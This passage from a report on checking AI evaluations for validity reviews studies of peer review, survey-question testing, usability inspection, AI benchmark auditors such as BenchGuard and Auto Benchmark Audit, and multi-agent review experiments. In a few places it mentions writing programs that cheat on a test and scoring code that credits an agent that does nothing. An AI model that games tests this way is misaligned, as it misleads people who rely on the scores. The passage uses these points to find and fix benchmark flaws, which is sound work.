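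Trained reviewers were also more likely to recommend rejection. For the second paper, 84% of the workshop group and 92% of the self-taught group did so. All the test papers deserved rejection, so the trial can't show how much of this difference came from better judgement and how much from harshness. The trained reviewers also found more errors, which suggests that at least some of it came from better judgement.

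Cochrane, an organization that summarizes medical evidence, reviewed ten studies and similarly concluded that training may slightly improve reviewers' ability to detect errors. It also found that emails reminding reviewers to check the items on a reporting checklist probably had little or no effect on how completely authors reported their work. This finding is about reminders and reporting, so a checklist of validity questions might do better or worse.

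### What experts make of survey questions

A survey question, like an item in an evaluation suite, is supposed to measure a construct, such as how people feel about their neighbours. It can fail because respondents misunderstand it or because the answer options don't fit.

To look for such problems, survey designers can ask experts to read the questions, or hold *cognitive interviews*, in which respondents think aloud while answering. They can also run a conventional pretest, in which interviewers try the questionnaire in the field, or use *behaviour coding*, which means recording how interviewers and respondents behave, for example when someone asks for a question to be repeated. Presser and Blair compared all four methods in 1994, and *Evaluating Survey Questions*, by Yan, Kreuter and Tourangeau, summarizes their results and those of later comparisons. Expert panels were the most cost-effective,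 and gave more consistent results from one panel to the next than cognitive interviews did. Experts and cognitive interviews were best at finding problems that would affect the analysis. Pretests and behaviour coding found the most problems for interviewers, which are hard to foresee by reading the questions.

Finding more problems is only an advantage if the problems are real. In a 2001 comparison by Rothgeb, Willis and Forsyth, a formal appraisal system with a list of possible faults produced the most complaints, but it also encouraged reviewers to make trivial ones. Informal expert review and cognitive interviews produced similar numbers of complaints, but about different questions.

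In a follow-up, the same researchers tested the original questions and revised versions in a real telephone survey. The questions that had attracted many complaints did cause more trouble, so the complaints had some predictive value. The revisions were less successful, so reviewers can be right about a flaw and still suggest a poor fix. Interviewers thought the new wording caused fewer problems for respondents but more for interviewers, and the reduction in missing answers was not statistically significant.

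Yan and colleagues compared experts' opinions with statistics on the answers. They used five sets of three questions, each set measuring one construct. Four experts rated every question from 1 (very good) to 5 (very bad). Two had written standard textbooks on questionnaire design, and one of the four was Presser. The researchers also held 45 cognitive interviews, 15 for each version of the questionnaire, and ran large web surveys.

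To estimate validity, they correlated the answers to each question with the answers to a related one. For example, they compared the number of books people read with their level of education. The observed correlation is

*r* × *v* × *ρ*,

where *r* is the question's reliability, *v* is its validity, and *ρ* is the true correlation between the two constructs. Since *ρ* is the same for all three questions in a set, the question with the highest correlation should be the most accurate. Comparing questions from different sets is harder because *ρ* may differ.

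People answered two of the sets of questions again about five weeks later, which let the researchers estimate reliability. The researchers had deliberately "damaged" one question in each of these sets. In the set about neighbours, they made the question vaguer by asking whether people were willing to help "other people".

| Question | Experts' mean rating (5 is worst) | Interviews with a problem | Validity correlation | Reliability correlation |
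|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbours: agree or disagree that they help neighbours | 4.25 | 27% | .318 | .449 |
| Neighbours: how willing they are to help | 4.50 | 21% | .341 | .566 |
| Neighbours: damaged version | 4.25 | 40% | .322 | .549 |
| Books: more than five this year? | 3.75 | 47% | .227 | .680 |
| Books: how many this year? | 3.50 | 50% | .226 | .717 |
| Books: damaged version | 2.75 | 47% | .231 | .725 |

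The experts singled out neither damaged question, and gave the one about books the best rating of its set. They may have been right not to object. The answers to the damaged questions were about as valid and reliable as the others, so the damage may have done little harm. Cognitive interviews did pick out the damaged question about neighbours, because problems came up in six of 15 interviews. But problems with one of the other questions came up in four of 15, and a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

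The table also gives some evidence on whether experts can predict reliability. Across the six questions, their ratings correlate with the reliability figures at about −.81, so the questions they disliked more tended to be less reliable. But this mostly reflects the difference between two topics, neighbours and reading habits. People's opinions of their neighbours may really change more in five weeks than their reading habits do, which would make the neighbour questions less reliable however well they were worded.

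The experts did worse on validity. Across all 15 questions, the ones they rated worse tended to have slightly *higher* validity, although the relationship was weak enough to be chance. Problems in cognitive interviews predicted validity much better, with a correlation of −.72 on a measure that Yan and colleagues adjusted to make the sets more comparable. The experts did better against a third standard, a statistical model that estimates how often each question puts people in the wrong category. Their ratings correlated at .53 with its error rates. But the model tended to estimate lower error rates for questions with lower validity, so how well the experts did depends on which standard one trusts. The validity estimates are also imperfect, since education is only a rough check on how many books someone reads.

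The experts also disagreed with one another. The median correlation between two experts' ratings was .36. Averaging helps, because individual quirks partly cancel out. If *c* is the typical correlation between two experts, the average ratings of two separate panels of *k* experts should correlate at about

*kc* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*c*),

which is .69 for panels of four and .82 for panels of eight. That makes the verdict more repeatable, but it does nothing about a mistake that most experts share. Even unanimity can be a poor guide to how much a flaw matters. All four experts gave the worst possible rating to a question that asked people to choose from ranges of doctor visits, such as three to four or five to six. Its validity correlation was indeed the weakest of its set, but only just, at .40 against .41 and .42.

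Agreement among experts is still useful for deciding what to check first. Yan and colleagues summarize a 2004 study by DeMaio and Landreth in which three teams held cognitive interviews about questions that experts had also reviewed. When at least two experts had named the same specific problem with a question, all three teams usually found a problem with that question too.

Interviews can also reveal problems that experts didn't anticipate. When Jansen and Hak tested questions about alcohol in 2005, respondents had trouble because of unusual drinking patterns and local ideas about what counts as drinking, which an expert in questionnaire design may know nothing about. The nearest equivalent for an AI evaluation is to watch models and people attempt the tasks, or to ask someone who does the work in question.

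Reviewers and statistical checks can flag different items in an educational test, partly because some real flaws don't distort the scores. Test publishers ask panels to look for items that may be unfair to a group of test takers. Statisticians look for *differential item functioning*, which occurs when people from different groups have the same overall ability but different chances of answering an item correctly. An item can insult a group without changing how its members answer, while another that looks harmless can favour students whose schools taught that topic. Even a careful panel may flag the first item and miss the second, because nothing in the second item's wording reveals the problem.

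### One interface, different problems

Usability experts look for features of a website or program that will cause users trouble. Like design flaws in AI evaluations, these are partly a matter of judgement, and reviewers of the same product often report very different problems.

*The evaluator effect* (2003) covers 11 studies of three common methods of evaluating interfaces. In a heuristic evaluation, a reviewer compares the interface with a list of general principles, such as consistency. In a cognitive walkthrough, reviewers go through a task step by step and answer set questions. In a thinking-aloud study, reviewers watch users who think aloud as they work. The studies measured agreement between two reviewers as the number of problems both found divided by the number at least one found. Average agreement between reviewers using the same method on the same system ranged from 5% to 65%,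 and no method was consistently better than the others.

Low agreement doesn't mean that the reviewers are making things up. Suppose each of two reviewers independently finds a share *p* of the real problems and raises no false alarms. Their agreement is then

*p*<sup>2</sup> / (2*p* − *p*<sup>2</sup>) = *p* / (2 − *p*),

which is only 18% if each finds 30% of the problems. So an organizer who dismissed every complaint that only one reviewer had made would throw away most of what the pair found. Those complaints need checking, since agreement is no help in distinguishing a rare insight from a mistake.

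Reviewers disagree even when they watch the same recordings of users. In *The evaluator effect in usability studies*, Jacobsen, Hertzum and John had four people analyse the same four videotaped sessions. Together they reported 93 problems, but only 20% of these were reported by all four, and 46% were each reported by only one person. Experience doesn't eliminate this disagreement. In *What you get is what you see* (Hertzum, Molich and Jacobsen, 2014), nine experienced professionals analysed recordings of moderated sessions, and each reported on average a third of the group's combined problems.

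*The evaluator effect* attributes disagreement between reviewers to vague goals, vague procedures and vague ideas of what counts as a problem. An organizer can address all three before reviewing an AI evaluation, for instance by deciding which claim the score is supposed to support. This should reduce the disagreement, but strict procedures didn't eliminate it from cognitive walkthroughs, and the paper's main advice is to use several reviewers.

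How many problems reviewers find also depends on their expertise. *Perspective-based Usability Inspection*, by Zhang, Basili and Shneiderman, cites Nielsen's summary of 19 studies of heuristic evaluation. Reviewers with no relevant expertise found around 20% of the problems, usability experts around 40%, and experts in both usability and the application's subject around 60%. The paper also cites a study by Jeffries and colleagues in which guidelines were a weak substitute for expertise. Three software engineers working from guidelines found about a sixth of the problems, and only a third of those came from applying the guidelines. The engineers found the rest from experience or by accident while checking something else.

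For a medical AI evaluation, Nielsen's figures suggest looking for someone who knows both measurement and medicine. Such people are rare, and the figures don't show whether a measurement expert and a doctor working together would do as well.

### Viewpoints on a web form

Zhang and colleagues ran the closest test of assigned viewpoints outside software documents. At a government organization, 24 professionals inspected two versions of an online form for collecting data. Version A was an ordinary web page, and version B was a less familiar-looking Java program. Twelve people used heuristic evaluation with nine principles. The other 12 each got one of three viewpoints, with four people per viewpoint:

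- **Novice use:** for each step, would someone new to the form know what to do, manage to do it, and understand the result?
- **Expert use:** could a practised user work quickly, with shortcuts, default values and little mouse movement?
- **Error handling:** what mistakes could a user make at each step, and does the form prevent them, explain them and help the user recover?

Each person worked alone for up to 100 minutes. Half started with version A and half with version B. Three experienced raters then went through everything people had reported, removed complaints that weren't usability problems, and added problems from a pilot study and two outside experts. This left 82 problems in version A and 61 in version B. The detection rates were:

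| | Heuristic evaluation | Assigned viewpoints |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer, version A | 8.4% | 10.4% |
| One reviewer, version B | 9.4% | 13.4% |
| Simulated team of three, version A | 21.8% | 27.7% |
| Simulated team of three, version B | 24.1% | 32.8% |

The viewpoints affected which problems people found. Reviewers assigned to error handling found 34% of the error-handling problems in version A and 29% in version B, while those using heuristic evaluation found 14% and 9%. Reviewers with the novice viewpoint also found more than twice as many novice problems as the heuristic group did. The expert viewpoint made no statistically significant difference, perhaps because all the reviewers were already experts on this kind of form. Each viewpoint had only four reviewers, but these results are better evidence of specialization than the software experiment at Lund, where the viewpoints made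 no detectable difference to what people found.

Zhang and colleagues emphasize that teams found about 30% more problems with viewpoints. The higher individual rates alone would produce almost all of that gain. By the same calculation as for NASA's software reviewers, raising the individual rate from 8.4% to 10.4% would raise a team's rate by 4.9 percentage points, and raising it from 9.4% to 13.4% would add 9.4 points. The actual gains were 5.9 and 8.7 points. As at NASA, there is little sign that teams gained much from members finding different problems.

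The three viewpoint groups together found 49 of the 61 problems in version B, but only six of these turned up in all three groups. Zhang and colleagues conclude that different viewpoints found fairly different problems, while noting that they had nothing to compare the overlap with. Low detection rates would produce a small overlap with or without specialization. If each reviewer had a 13.4% chance of finding any given problem, regardless of viewpoint, three groups of four would find about 50 problems in total, and about five of these would turn up in all three groups.

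If the advantage comes from individuals, it matters whether the two groups were equally good at the start. Zhang and colleagues assigned people at random and tried to balance their backgrounds, but schedule changes left the viewpoint group with three cognitive researchers and three programmers, while the heuristic group had one and five. The difference in individual detection rates wasn't statistically significant on either version. For teams, the researchers used a permutation test like the one at NASA. The real viewpoint group found more problems than most of the 2.7 million possible groups of 12, with *p*-values of .097 for version A and .045 for version B. This is moderate evidence for an advantage, but the advantage could come from the viewpoints or from the people who used them. Basili had also helped develop the method for software, and developers of a method have tended to get better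 results with it.

However, the experiment may underestimate what viewpoints can do. Some reviewers said they couldn't follow the instructions because it would take too long or because they didn't fully understand them. Almost nobody looked at the instructions again for the second form. Concentrating on one viewpoint also didn't seem to make people miss the worst problems. In version A, the viewpoint group found every major problem that the heuristic group found, plus nine more. In version B, each group found four major problems that the other missed.

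Zhang and colleagues also describe a study in which Desurvire had people examine flowcharts of a voice interface from ten viewpoints in turn, including those of a Freudian, a worried mother and a spoiled child. The approach looked promising for developers and non-experts. But going through the same flowcharts ten times gives anyone many more chances to notice a problem, so the benefit may have come from the repetition rather than the number of viewpoints.

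Zhang and colleagues removed false alarms before counting, so their comparison doesn't measure them, but they cite an experiment by Sears that does. Sears tested a method in which each reviewer first works through a list of user tasks with some guiding questions, and then explores the interface freely with general principles in mind. Reviewers found about as many problems this way as with heuristic evaluation, but raised far fewer false alarms. Someone reviewing an AI evaluation could similarly start with an assigned task, such as writing a program that cheats on the test, and then use the remaining time to look for any other flaw.

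## How well do AI models find flaws in evaluations?

An AI model can read every task in an evaluation suite, including the scoring code, for less than an expert would charge for an hour. Several research groups have therefore built AI auditors. Most of these auditors compare the parts of a task and report contradictions between them, which is narrower than judging whether the task measures what it is meant to measure.

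### How an AI auditor works

BenchGuard is an auditor for benchmarks in which an AI agent has to produce something by running code, such as a data analysis. Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, released it in April 2026. Each task in such a benchmark has four parts: the instruction that the agent receives, a reference solution, a script that scores the agent's output, and the environment, meaning the software and files on the computer where everything runs. BenchGuard puts all four into one prompt and has a language model work through six phases:

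1. Work out from the instruction what the agent has to produce.
2. Trace the reference solution line by line and check that it does what the instruction asks.
3. Check that the scoring script tests the same thing and accepts every valid form of answer.
4. Look for missing, contradictory or impossible requirements in the instruction.
5. Look for faults in the environment, such as missing software or wrong file paths.
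6. Merge duplicates and write the report.

The third phase could catch a scorer that rejects "$7.00", as HELM's did. In the fourth phase, the model ignores missing details that an agent could find in the data, such as a column name. But it reports a missing statistical threshold, because an agent couldn't tell from the data which threshold was intended.

A single wrong file name can look like a fault in the instruction, the solution and the environment, so the model reports two complaints as one flaw if one correction would remove both. It splits a complaint in two if someone could fix one half without fixing the other. The model also has to cite lines of code as evidence and state its confidence from 0 to 1, and BenchGuard drops findings with a confidence below 0.3. Tu and colleagues warn that these confidence scores are not calibrated, so a score of 0.8 doesn't mean that 80% of such findings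 are right.

### Flaws that experts had missed, and flaws that they had found

ScienceAgentBench contains 102 data-analysis tasks from fields such as geoscience and computational biology. Nine subject experts helped validate it, but BenchGuard still found 12 flaws, all of which the benchmark's makers confirmed. One instruction tells the agent to analyse a particular file of heart recordings, while the reference solution uses a different file. Another asks for a list of drugs in SMILES, a notation for chemical structures, but the scoring script checks for names such as "Foscarnet", so an agent that followed the instruction would fail.

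Tu and colleagues then counted how many of the 12 flaws each of five models found. Claude Opus 4.6 found ten, the other four models found seven each, and together they found 11. These figures are weak evidence of how many flaws the models miss, because the list contains only flaws that BenchGuard had already found.

BIXBench, a set of bioinformatics tasks, provides a better test. Experts had re-reviewed 50 of its tasks without BenchGuard and revised 17. Tu and colleagues divided the revisions into 24 issues and counted a match as exact when a model identified the same root cause.

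| Model | Issues matched exactly (of 24) | Findings to sort | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 11 | 114 | $0.53 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9 | 43 | $2.31 |
| GPT-5.4 | 12 | 102 | $1.92 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 13 | 66 | $5.98 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8 | 58 | $3.64 |
| All five pooled | 20 | 383 | $14.38 |

Five of the 20 issues in the pooled result came from only one model. Keeping only the issues that at least three models matched would have left 11, fewer than Opus 4.6 found alone.

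The total of 20 depends somewhat on which model matches findings to issues. Gemini 3.0 Flash produced that total, and Tu and colleagues checked its exact matches by hand without finding a mistake. The total was 19 with GPT-5.4 and 17 with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Of the 24 issues, 21 were instructions that left something out or could mean more than one thing. For example, one question asked about "benign" gene variants without saying whether "likely benign" ones count. The reference solution has to resolve any such ambiguity or omission, so a model can find it by comparing the solution with the instruction. The result is good evidence that AI models can find underspecified tasks, but weak evidence about whether they can find other kinds of flaws.

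Fewer than five models may be enough to get this result. Tu and colleagues also gave the audit procedure to coding agents, which explored the benchmark's files themselves. Working alone, OpenAI's Codex matched 20 of the 24 issues and Anthropic's Claude Code matched 14. On ScienceAgentBench, however, Claude Code matched ten of the 12 flaws and Codex matched seven.

### The other 272 findings

Of the 383 findings on BIXBench, 111 at least partly matched an issue that an expert had raised. The other 272 may include real flaws that the experts missed, since human reviewers seldom find everything. Deng and colleagues sorted the comments in reviews of 3,900 machine learning papers into 23 kinds. The average reviewer made about five kinds of comment, and all the reviewers of a paper together made about nine.

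Tu and colleagues went through the 272 in less than an hour and sorted them as follows:

| Finding | Number |
|---|---|
| Complaint about scoring, with no demonstrated harm | 112 |
| Objection to a defensible scientific choice | 48 |
| Request for information that the test software already supplies | 44 |
| Fair request for clarification that wouldn't affect scores | 44 |
| Apparent contradiction that changes the answer | 24 |

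The 24 apparent contradictions come from just five tasks, because several models reported the same ones. In one task, the scoring software removes the minus sign from an answer. In another, the reference solution leaves out two biological samples that the instruction never mentions. All five models objected to this omission, but the experts hadn't. Tu and colleagues suggest that whoever wrote the solution had a scientific reason for leaving the samples out and didn't think to mention it.

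BenchGuard probably found five faulty tasks that the experts had missed, though this is its own developers' judgement. It also produced 204 findings, more than half of the total, that gave no clear reason to change anything. Sorting the findings for 50 tasks takes only an hour, but a suite with 5,000 tasks would need about 100 hours at the same rate, and the sorter would have to know the subject.

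Correcting the flaws doesn't always change the scores much. ScienceAgentBench released a repaired version after checking the issues that BenchGuard had raised. The reported results moved by at most two percentage points, and one of them went down. But those models scored low to begin with, so most of their failures had other causes.

### An audit of 168 benchmarks

*Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) presents Auto Benchmark Audit, an agent for auditing benchmarks at scale. It opens a task's files, runs commands and follows up on what it finds, whereas BenchGuard's standard version reads everything in a single pass. To judge how serious a problem is, the agent predicts what would happen if five competent developers were given the instruction but couldn't see the tests. It considers the task flawed if most of them would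 produce solutions that the tests reject, but not if the task is clear and merely difficult.

In May 2026 Wang and colleagues reported results for 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. The tool, running on Claude Opus 4.7, reported major issues in 25.7% of the tasks and only minor ones in another 15.1%. Wang and colleagues checked 56 of the major issues by hand, all from 12 prominent benchmarks, and judged 73% correct and 91% at least partly correct. If those rates held across all 168 benchmarks, about 19% to 23% of the tasks would have a real major issue that the tool reported.

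The tool also misses flaws, so the true share could be higher. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2, a benchmark of command-line tasks, had proposed repairs without seeing the audit, and Wang and colleagues identified 21 issues that these repairs addressed. The tool had found 14 of them exactly and three partly, helped by records of agents attempting the tasks. This test is more convincing than the one on ScienceAgentBench because the list of issues came from people trying to fix the benchmark.

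Letting the auditor explore seems to have helped only modestly. When both tools ran on Claude Opus 4.6, Auto Benchmark Audit matched 15 of the 24 BIXBench issues and BenchGuard matched 13, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Each found 10 of the 12 flaws in ScienceAgentBench. Auto Benchmark Audit costs about $0.60 per task with Opus 4.7, while BenchGuard cost about $0.12 with Opus 4.6.

Safety and alignment benchmarks had the highest rate of major issues, 42.2%. Wang and colleagues attribute this largely to complicated scoring, such as AI judges and rubrics with gaps. But three datasets account for much of the excess: BenchmarkCards (197 of 200 tasks), PrefCleanBench (115 of 116) and SeCodePLT (176 of 200). Without them the rate would be about a third. BenchmarkCards is a collection of documentation about benchmarks, so asking whether a developer could pass its "tasks" makes little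 sense. The 42.2% is also a poor guide to any particular safety benchmark, because rates varied widely. The tool found major issues in only 12 of 150 tasks in DeceptionBench and six of 200 in SAGE-Eval.

Suh, Ji and colleagues describe a similar auditor, COBA, in *AgentSuite* (2026). It combines fixed rules with a language model's review to find mismatches between the user's request, the tools, the expected answer and the scoring. They report that it closely matches expert reviewers on widely used agent benchmarks. This is encouraging, but the experts and the auditor could be missing the same flaws.

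A clean result from any of these tools does not show that people draw valid conclusions from a benchmark's scores. Auto Benchmark Audit found major issues in only five of the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond, a subset of the GPQA science questions. This is evidence that most of the questions are answerable and have correct answer keys, but not that a high score demonstrates reasoning in general, an inference that Salaudeen and colleagues questioned. Neither the tool's rubric nor BenchGuard's six phases cover what people conclude from the score.

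An auditor could still find some design flaws with Wang and colleagues' rubric. It covers tests that accept trivially wrong answers, so the auditor could notice that τ-bench gives credit to an agent that does nothing. The rubric is less help in finding that BBQ's scores mix bias with poor reasoning, because BBQ's instruction, answer key and scoring are consistent with each other.

### Can models judge the design of an experiment?

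*Tampered ML*, from October 2026, tests something closer to this kind of judgement, using 1,858 pairs of plans for machine learning experiments. One plan in each pair comes from a published paper, and the other is the same plan with a flaw added. The plans are about 1,050 words long, and the flaw typically changes only 2% of the text. The model sees each pair in both orders and has to choose the sounder plan. It gets credit only if it chooses the original both times, so random guessing would score 25%.

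The two best models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, were right in both orders about 78% to 79% of the time. Fable 5 declined to answer some pairs, so its figure uses Opus 5's answers for those. Claude Opus 4.6, the best single model in BenchGuard's test on BIXBench, scored only 43%. Results for older auditors may therefore be a poor guide to current ones, even within the same model family.

The 78% probably understates how well Opus 5 judges these plans. Human validators reviewed 210 items, and their verdicts imply that about 86% of the pairs contain a real and consequential flaw (95% confidence interval 81% to 91%). In the others, the altered plan may be just as good as the original. If Opus 5 did no better than guessing on those, its accuracy on the valid pairs would be

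(0.779 − 0.14 × 0.25) / 0.86 = 0.87,

or 87%. The researchers had also removed pairs that a panel of models found easy.

But someone who reviews a real evaluation doesn't have a corrected version to compare it with. When the models rated each plan separately on a scale of 0 to 100, Opus 5 scored the original higher than the altered plan 68.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This result is much less impressive, but more relevant to anyone who wants a model to review a new evaluation suite.

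The models often identified the flaw but didn't give it enough weight. In some cases, Opus 4.6 chose the right plan in one order and the flawed plan when the two were swapped. In 92% of these cases, its reasoning for the right answer identified the planted flaw.

Some models mistook detail for rigour. In one altered plan, captions leaked information to the system under test. One model preferred this plan to the original because it disclosed the leak, whereas the original left that part of the procedure unspecified. Other models defended a flaw as common practice in the field, or repeated the altered plan's own justification for it. An AI reviewer that makes these mistakes could rate an invalid benchmark too highly if the benchmark is conventional and thoroughly documented.

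The "measurement mismatch" category in *Tampered ML* is the closest to a construct validity flaw. It covers experiments whose metric, baseline or reference point doesn't fit the claim, so they measure the wrong thing even if every calculation is correct. Stronger models did better than weaker ones in this category, as in the other seven, but the pattern was less clear among the leading models. The results by category appear only in a chart, so there is no exact detection rate to compare with the overall 78%.

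In a further test on 896 of the harder pairs, Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did better when told that one of the plans had a flaw. Naming the type of flaw produced the largest additional gain. An organizer could likewise tell an AI reviewer to look for measurement mismatch, but couldn't guarantee that there was one to find. In a real review, this might lead to more false alarms, because the experiment on prompt framing showed that telling a model to expect errors can simply make it report more of them. This test couldn't measure false alarms, since the models only chose between two plans.

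### AI and human reviewers on the same papers

In May 2026, Kim, Yoon and colleagues published *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, which directly compares AI reviewers with human experts. They collected the original peer reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals, and had three AI models review the same manuscripts. The models could also open supplementary files and code. Then 45 scientists spent 469 hours judging whether each of 2,960 criticisms was correct and, if so, whether it was significant and had enough evidence behind it.

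| Reviewer | Correct | Correct, significant and well supported |
|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human on each paper | 92.3% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 50.2% |
| Lowest-rated human on each paper | 79.1% | 36.2% |

The AI models made more mistakes than the top-rated human but raised fewer trivial points. In the last column, only GPT-5.2's lead over the top-rated human is statistically significant.

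That lead may be partly due to the rules. Each model could make at most five criticisms per paper, while the human reviews contained nearly nine on average. Kim and colleagues regard the limit as a stricter bar for the AI models, but it also encourages a reviewer to leave out typos and minor requests, which raises the share of good criticisms. The top-rated human reviewers received 544 ratings in the best category, compared with 259 for GPT-5.2. The number of good criticisms may matter more than the share to the makers of an evaluation suite, who want to fix as many flaws as possible.

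The ratings are uncertain. When two scientists rated the same criticism, they agreed on whether it was correct 86% of the time, but agreed on its significance only 60% of the time.

About 26% of the AI criticisms matched nothing in any human review of the paper. Of these, 82% were correct, compared with 84% of the criticisms that did match. Because independent scientists judged the criticisms, this is stronger evidence that an AI reviewer's unmatched criticisms are worth checking than the sorting of BIXBench findings is. However, the criticisms were of research papers, and the models had to choose their five best points. An auditor that can report any number of problems may be correct much less often.

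When the scientists commented on the mistakes, they most often said that the AI reviewers lacked knowledge of a field's norms. GPT-5.2 criticized a particle physics paper for not giving enough detail to reproduce the analysis, but an expert replied that CERN keeps such details internally and doesn't expect authors to publish them. The AI reviewers also often reported something as missing when the paper contained it. Claude Opus 4.5 reported that a study of air pollution had not corrected for a known bias, although the manuscript described the correction and gave its equation. Anyone with the manuscript can check this second kind of error quickly, but checking the first kind requires knowledge of the field. So does checking the 48 BIXBench findings that were objections to defensible scientific choices.

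The scientists praised the models for their attention to statistics and for reading code. One expert was impressed that GPT-5.2 had compared a paper's equations with its code, which the expert doesn't regularly do because it takes so long. Reading code should be even more useful in a review of an AI evaluation, where the code determines which answers earn credit.

A larger comparison, *PRISM* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026), found no consistent advantage for human or AI reviewers. Human reviews of machine learning papers contained 31% of the known critical flaws, compared with 35% for the AI system DeepReview and 22% for another, CycleReviewer. An AI judge compiled the list of known flaws from human and AI reviews, so the list leaves out any flaw that no reviewer raised. The ScienceAgentBench list has the same gap.

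Kim and colleagues also compared every criticism from one reviewer with every criticism from another reviewer of the same paper. Two AI models made the same point in 21% of these pairs, and two humans in only about 3%. Part of this gap arises because the AI reviews were shorter. They had about four criticisms each, so 21% is three or four matches among about 16 pairs. The human reviews had about nine each, so 3% is two or three matches among about 81 pairs. Even so, a second AI model mostly repeated the first, while a second human mostly raised new points. Pooling models was more useful on BIXBench, where it raised exact matches from 13 to 20, but all five models there had the same instructions and read the same files.

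## Does dividing a review among AI agents help?

A team of AI reviewers usually differs from a single one in three ways. Each agent gets only some of the questions, each has a role such as "theorist" or "harsh critic", and the team makes more calls to the model. If the team finds more flaws, any of these differences could be the reason. The reason matters because running the same agent three times is easy, while dividing the questions or writing good roles takes thought.

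Schluntz and Zhang's 2024 guide on Anthropic's engineering blog recommends dividing the questions, because a complex task with several considerations generally goes better when each has its own model call. As Liu points out, the guide offers no data for this. The credit memo experiment tested a narrow version of the advice.

### Three agents, two requirements each

A program wrote 300 memos of about 1,100 words, each of which had to meet six requirements. For example, every statement of the applicant's monthly income had to agree, and sums involving income had to be correct. Of the 1,800 requirements across all the memos, 664 were not met. The single agent judged all six requirements in one call, while the team's three agents each read the whole memo and judged two. The agents used the same model, had no roles and didn't communicate.

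Some defects were plain contradictions, some were wrong sums, and a third kind came with an explanation. For example, one memo gives a monthly income of NT$37,000 but tests affordability on NT$31,700, with a note that this excludes NT$5,300 of overtime. The subtraction is correct, but the lower figure contradicts the rest of the memo. Defects of this third kind are the most interesting for a validity review, because people who design a flawed evaluation often give a plausible reason for their choices.

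The table shows the share of defects caught, then the share of sound points wrongly flagged. The last two columns are for the single agent run three times.

| Model | Single agent | Team | Flagged in any of three runs | Flagged in at least two runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 9B | 61.3% / 16.0% | 73.3% / 25.4% | 85.4% / 35.1% | 58.9% / 14.0% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 79.2% / 4.7% | 83.4% / 7.6% | 95.6% / 17.4% | 84.0% / 4.8% |
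| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 82.5% / 1.3% | 87.7% / 2.5% | 92.9% / 2.9% | 84.3% / 0.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 99.4% / 0.0% | 99.1% / 1.3% | 100% / 0.1% | 99.7% / 0.0% |

On the three models other than Sonnet, the team caught 8 to 10 percentage points more of the explained defects than the single agent did. After a correction for multiple tests, this gain was statistically significant on Qwen3.5 27B and Haiku. The team also raised more false alarms on all four models, and the increase was significant on all but Haiku. The single Sonnet agent caught nearly everything, so a team had little room to improve. The Sonnet team caught two fewer defects and raised 15 false alarms, while the single agent raised none.

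Balanced accuracy, the average of the detection rate and the share of sound statements passed, changed by two points or less on every model. The agents may have become more likely to flag statements in general, rather than better at telling defects from sound statements. Liu's analysis is consistent with this but can't confirm it. On Haiku, the uncertainty is wide enough that real improvement could explain the whole gain.

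The effect of dividing the work also depended on whether agents were told to decide each requirement once and not go back to it. Liu gave every agent this instruction, then repeated the test on 100 memos without it. On Qwen3.5 27B, the team's lead in detection fell from 7.1 points to 0.4, and its excess of false alarms grew from 3.5 points to 12.3. Part of this came from calls that hit the output limit before producing a verdict. On Haiku, the team's lead in detection grew from 2.2 points to 7.1.

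### What the other agents are checking

Most of the Sonnet team's 15 false alarms came from the agent that checked whether statements of income agreed. It objected to a correct sentence that added a housing allowance to the applicant's monthly income, which another agent was responsible for judging. The single agent, which had both requirements, didn't make this mistake.

Liu then showed each agent the other four requirements and told it that other reviewers were judging them. Sonnet's false alarms fell from 15 to 3, and Haiku's fell from 28 to 15, the same number as a single Haiku agent raised. Haiku's drop was significant only before correction for multiple tests. Qwen3.5 27B's false alarms fell from 86 to 71, which could be chance, and Qwen3.5 9B's rose.

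The list may have helped by showing the agents where their job ended. It may also have made them more cautious, since it showed that others were reviewing too. The experiment can't separate these explanations. Detection also fell by about two points on Haiku and Qwen3.5 27B, which suggests some extra caution, but those drops weren't significant.

In 17 of the Haiku team's 28 false alarms, the agent had quoted a real defect that came under another agent's requirement. Without those 17, the team raised no more false alarms than the single agent, so Liu's figures probably overstate the harm of dividing the work among Haiku agents.

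### Running the same agent three times

The single agent ran three times on each memo, matching the team's three calls. When Liu counted a point as flagged if any of the three runs flagged it, the single agent caught more defects than the team on every model and had higher balanced accuracy. This second lead was significant on the two Claude models, at 2.4 points for Haiku and 1.1 for Sonnet. The Qwen comparison is harder to interpret because Liu used a more random setting for the repeated runs. The three runs also used more tokens than the team, about 3 times as many as one call compared with 2.2 to 2.4 times for the team.

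Repeated runs can also help separate defects from false alarms. Among the points Haiku flagged at least once, it flagged about 91% of the real defects again, but only about a tenth of the sound points. Counting only points flagged at least twice therefore caught more defects and raised fewer false alarms than a single call.

This worked much less well on Qwen3.5 9B, which raised about 40% of its false alarms at least twice. It often marked figures as wrong because they were rounded to one decimal place, and running the model again doesn't correct that kind of error.

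In a test of code review agents, *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) found that multi-agent setups improved bug detection by 2.8% on average, at 3.68 times the cost. More comprehensive instructions gave better results for the money. An organizer can also spend more on a single run. In the same test, increasing one model's effort setting from low to maximum raised its detection rate from about 36% to 57%, but at 23 times the cost. In *When Single Agent Is Enough* (2026), a multi-agent code reviewer used about 47,000 tokens per case, compared with about 1,600 for a single agent.

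### When flaws are rare

In Liu's memos, 37% of the points had a defect, which is far more than in most real documents, so false alarms matter more in practice. Using the same cost formula as before, the team does less harm than a single call when

*w*<sub>M</sub> / *w*<sub>F</sub> > (Δ*F* / Δ*H*) × (1 − *p*) / *p*.

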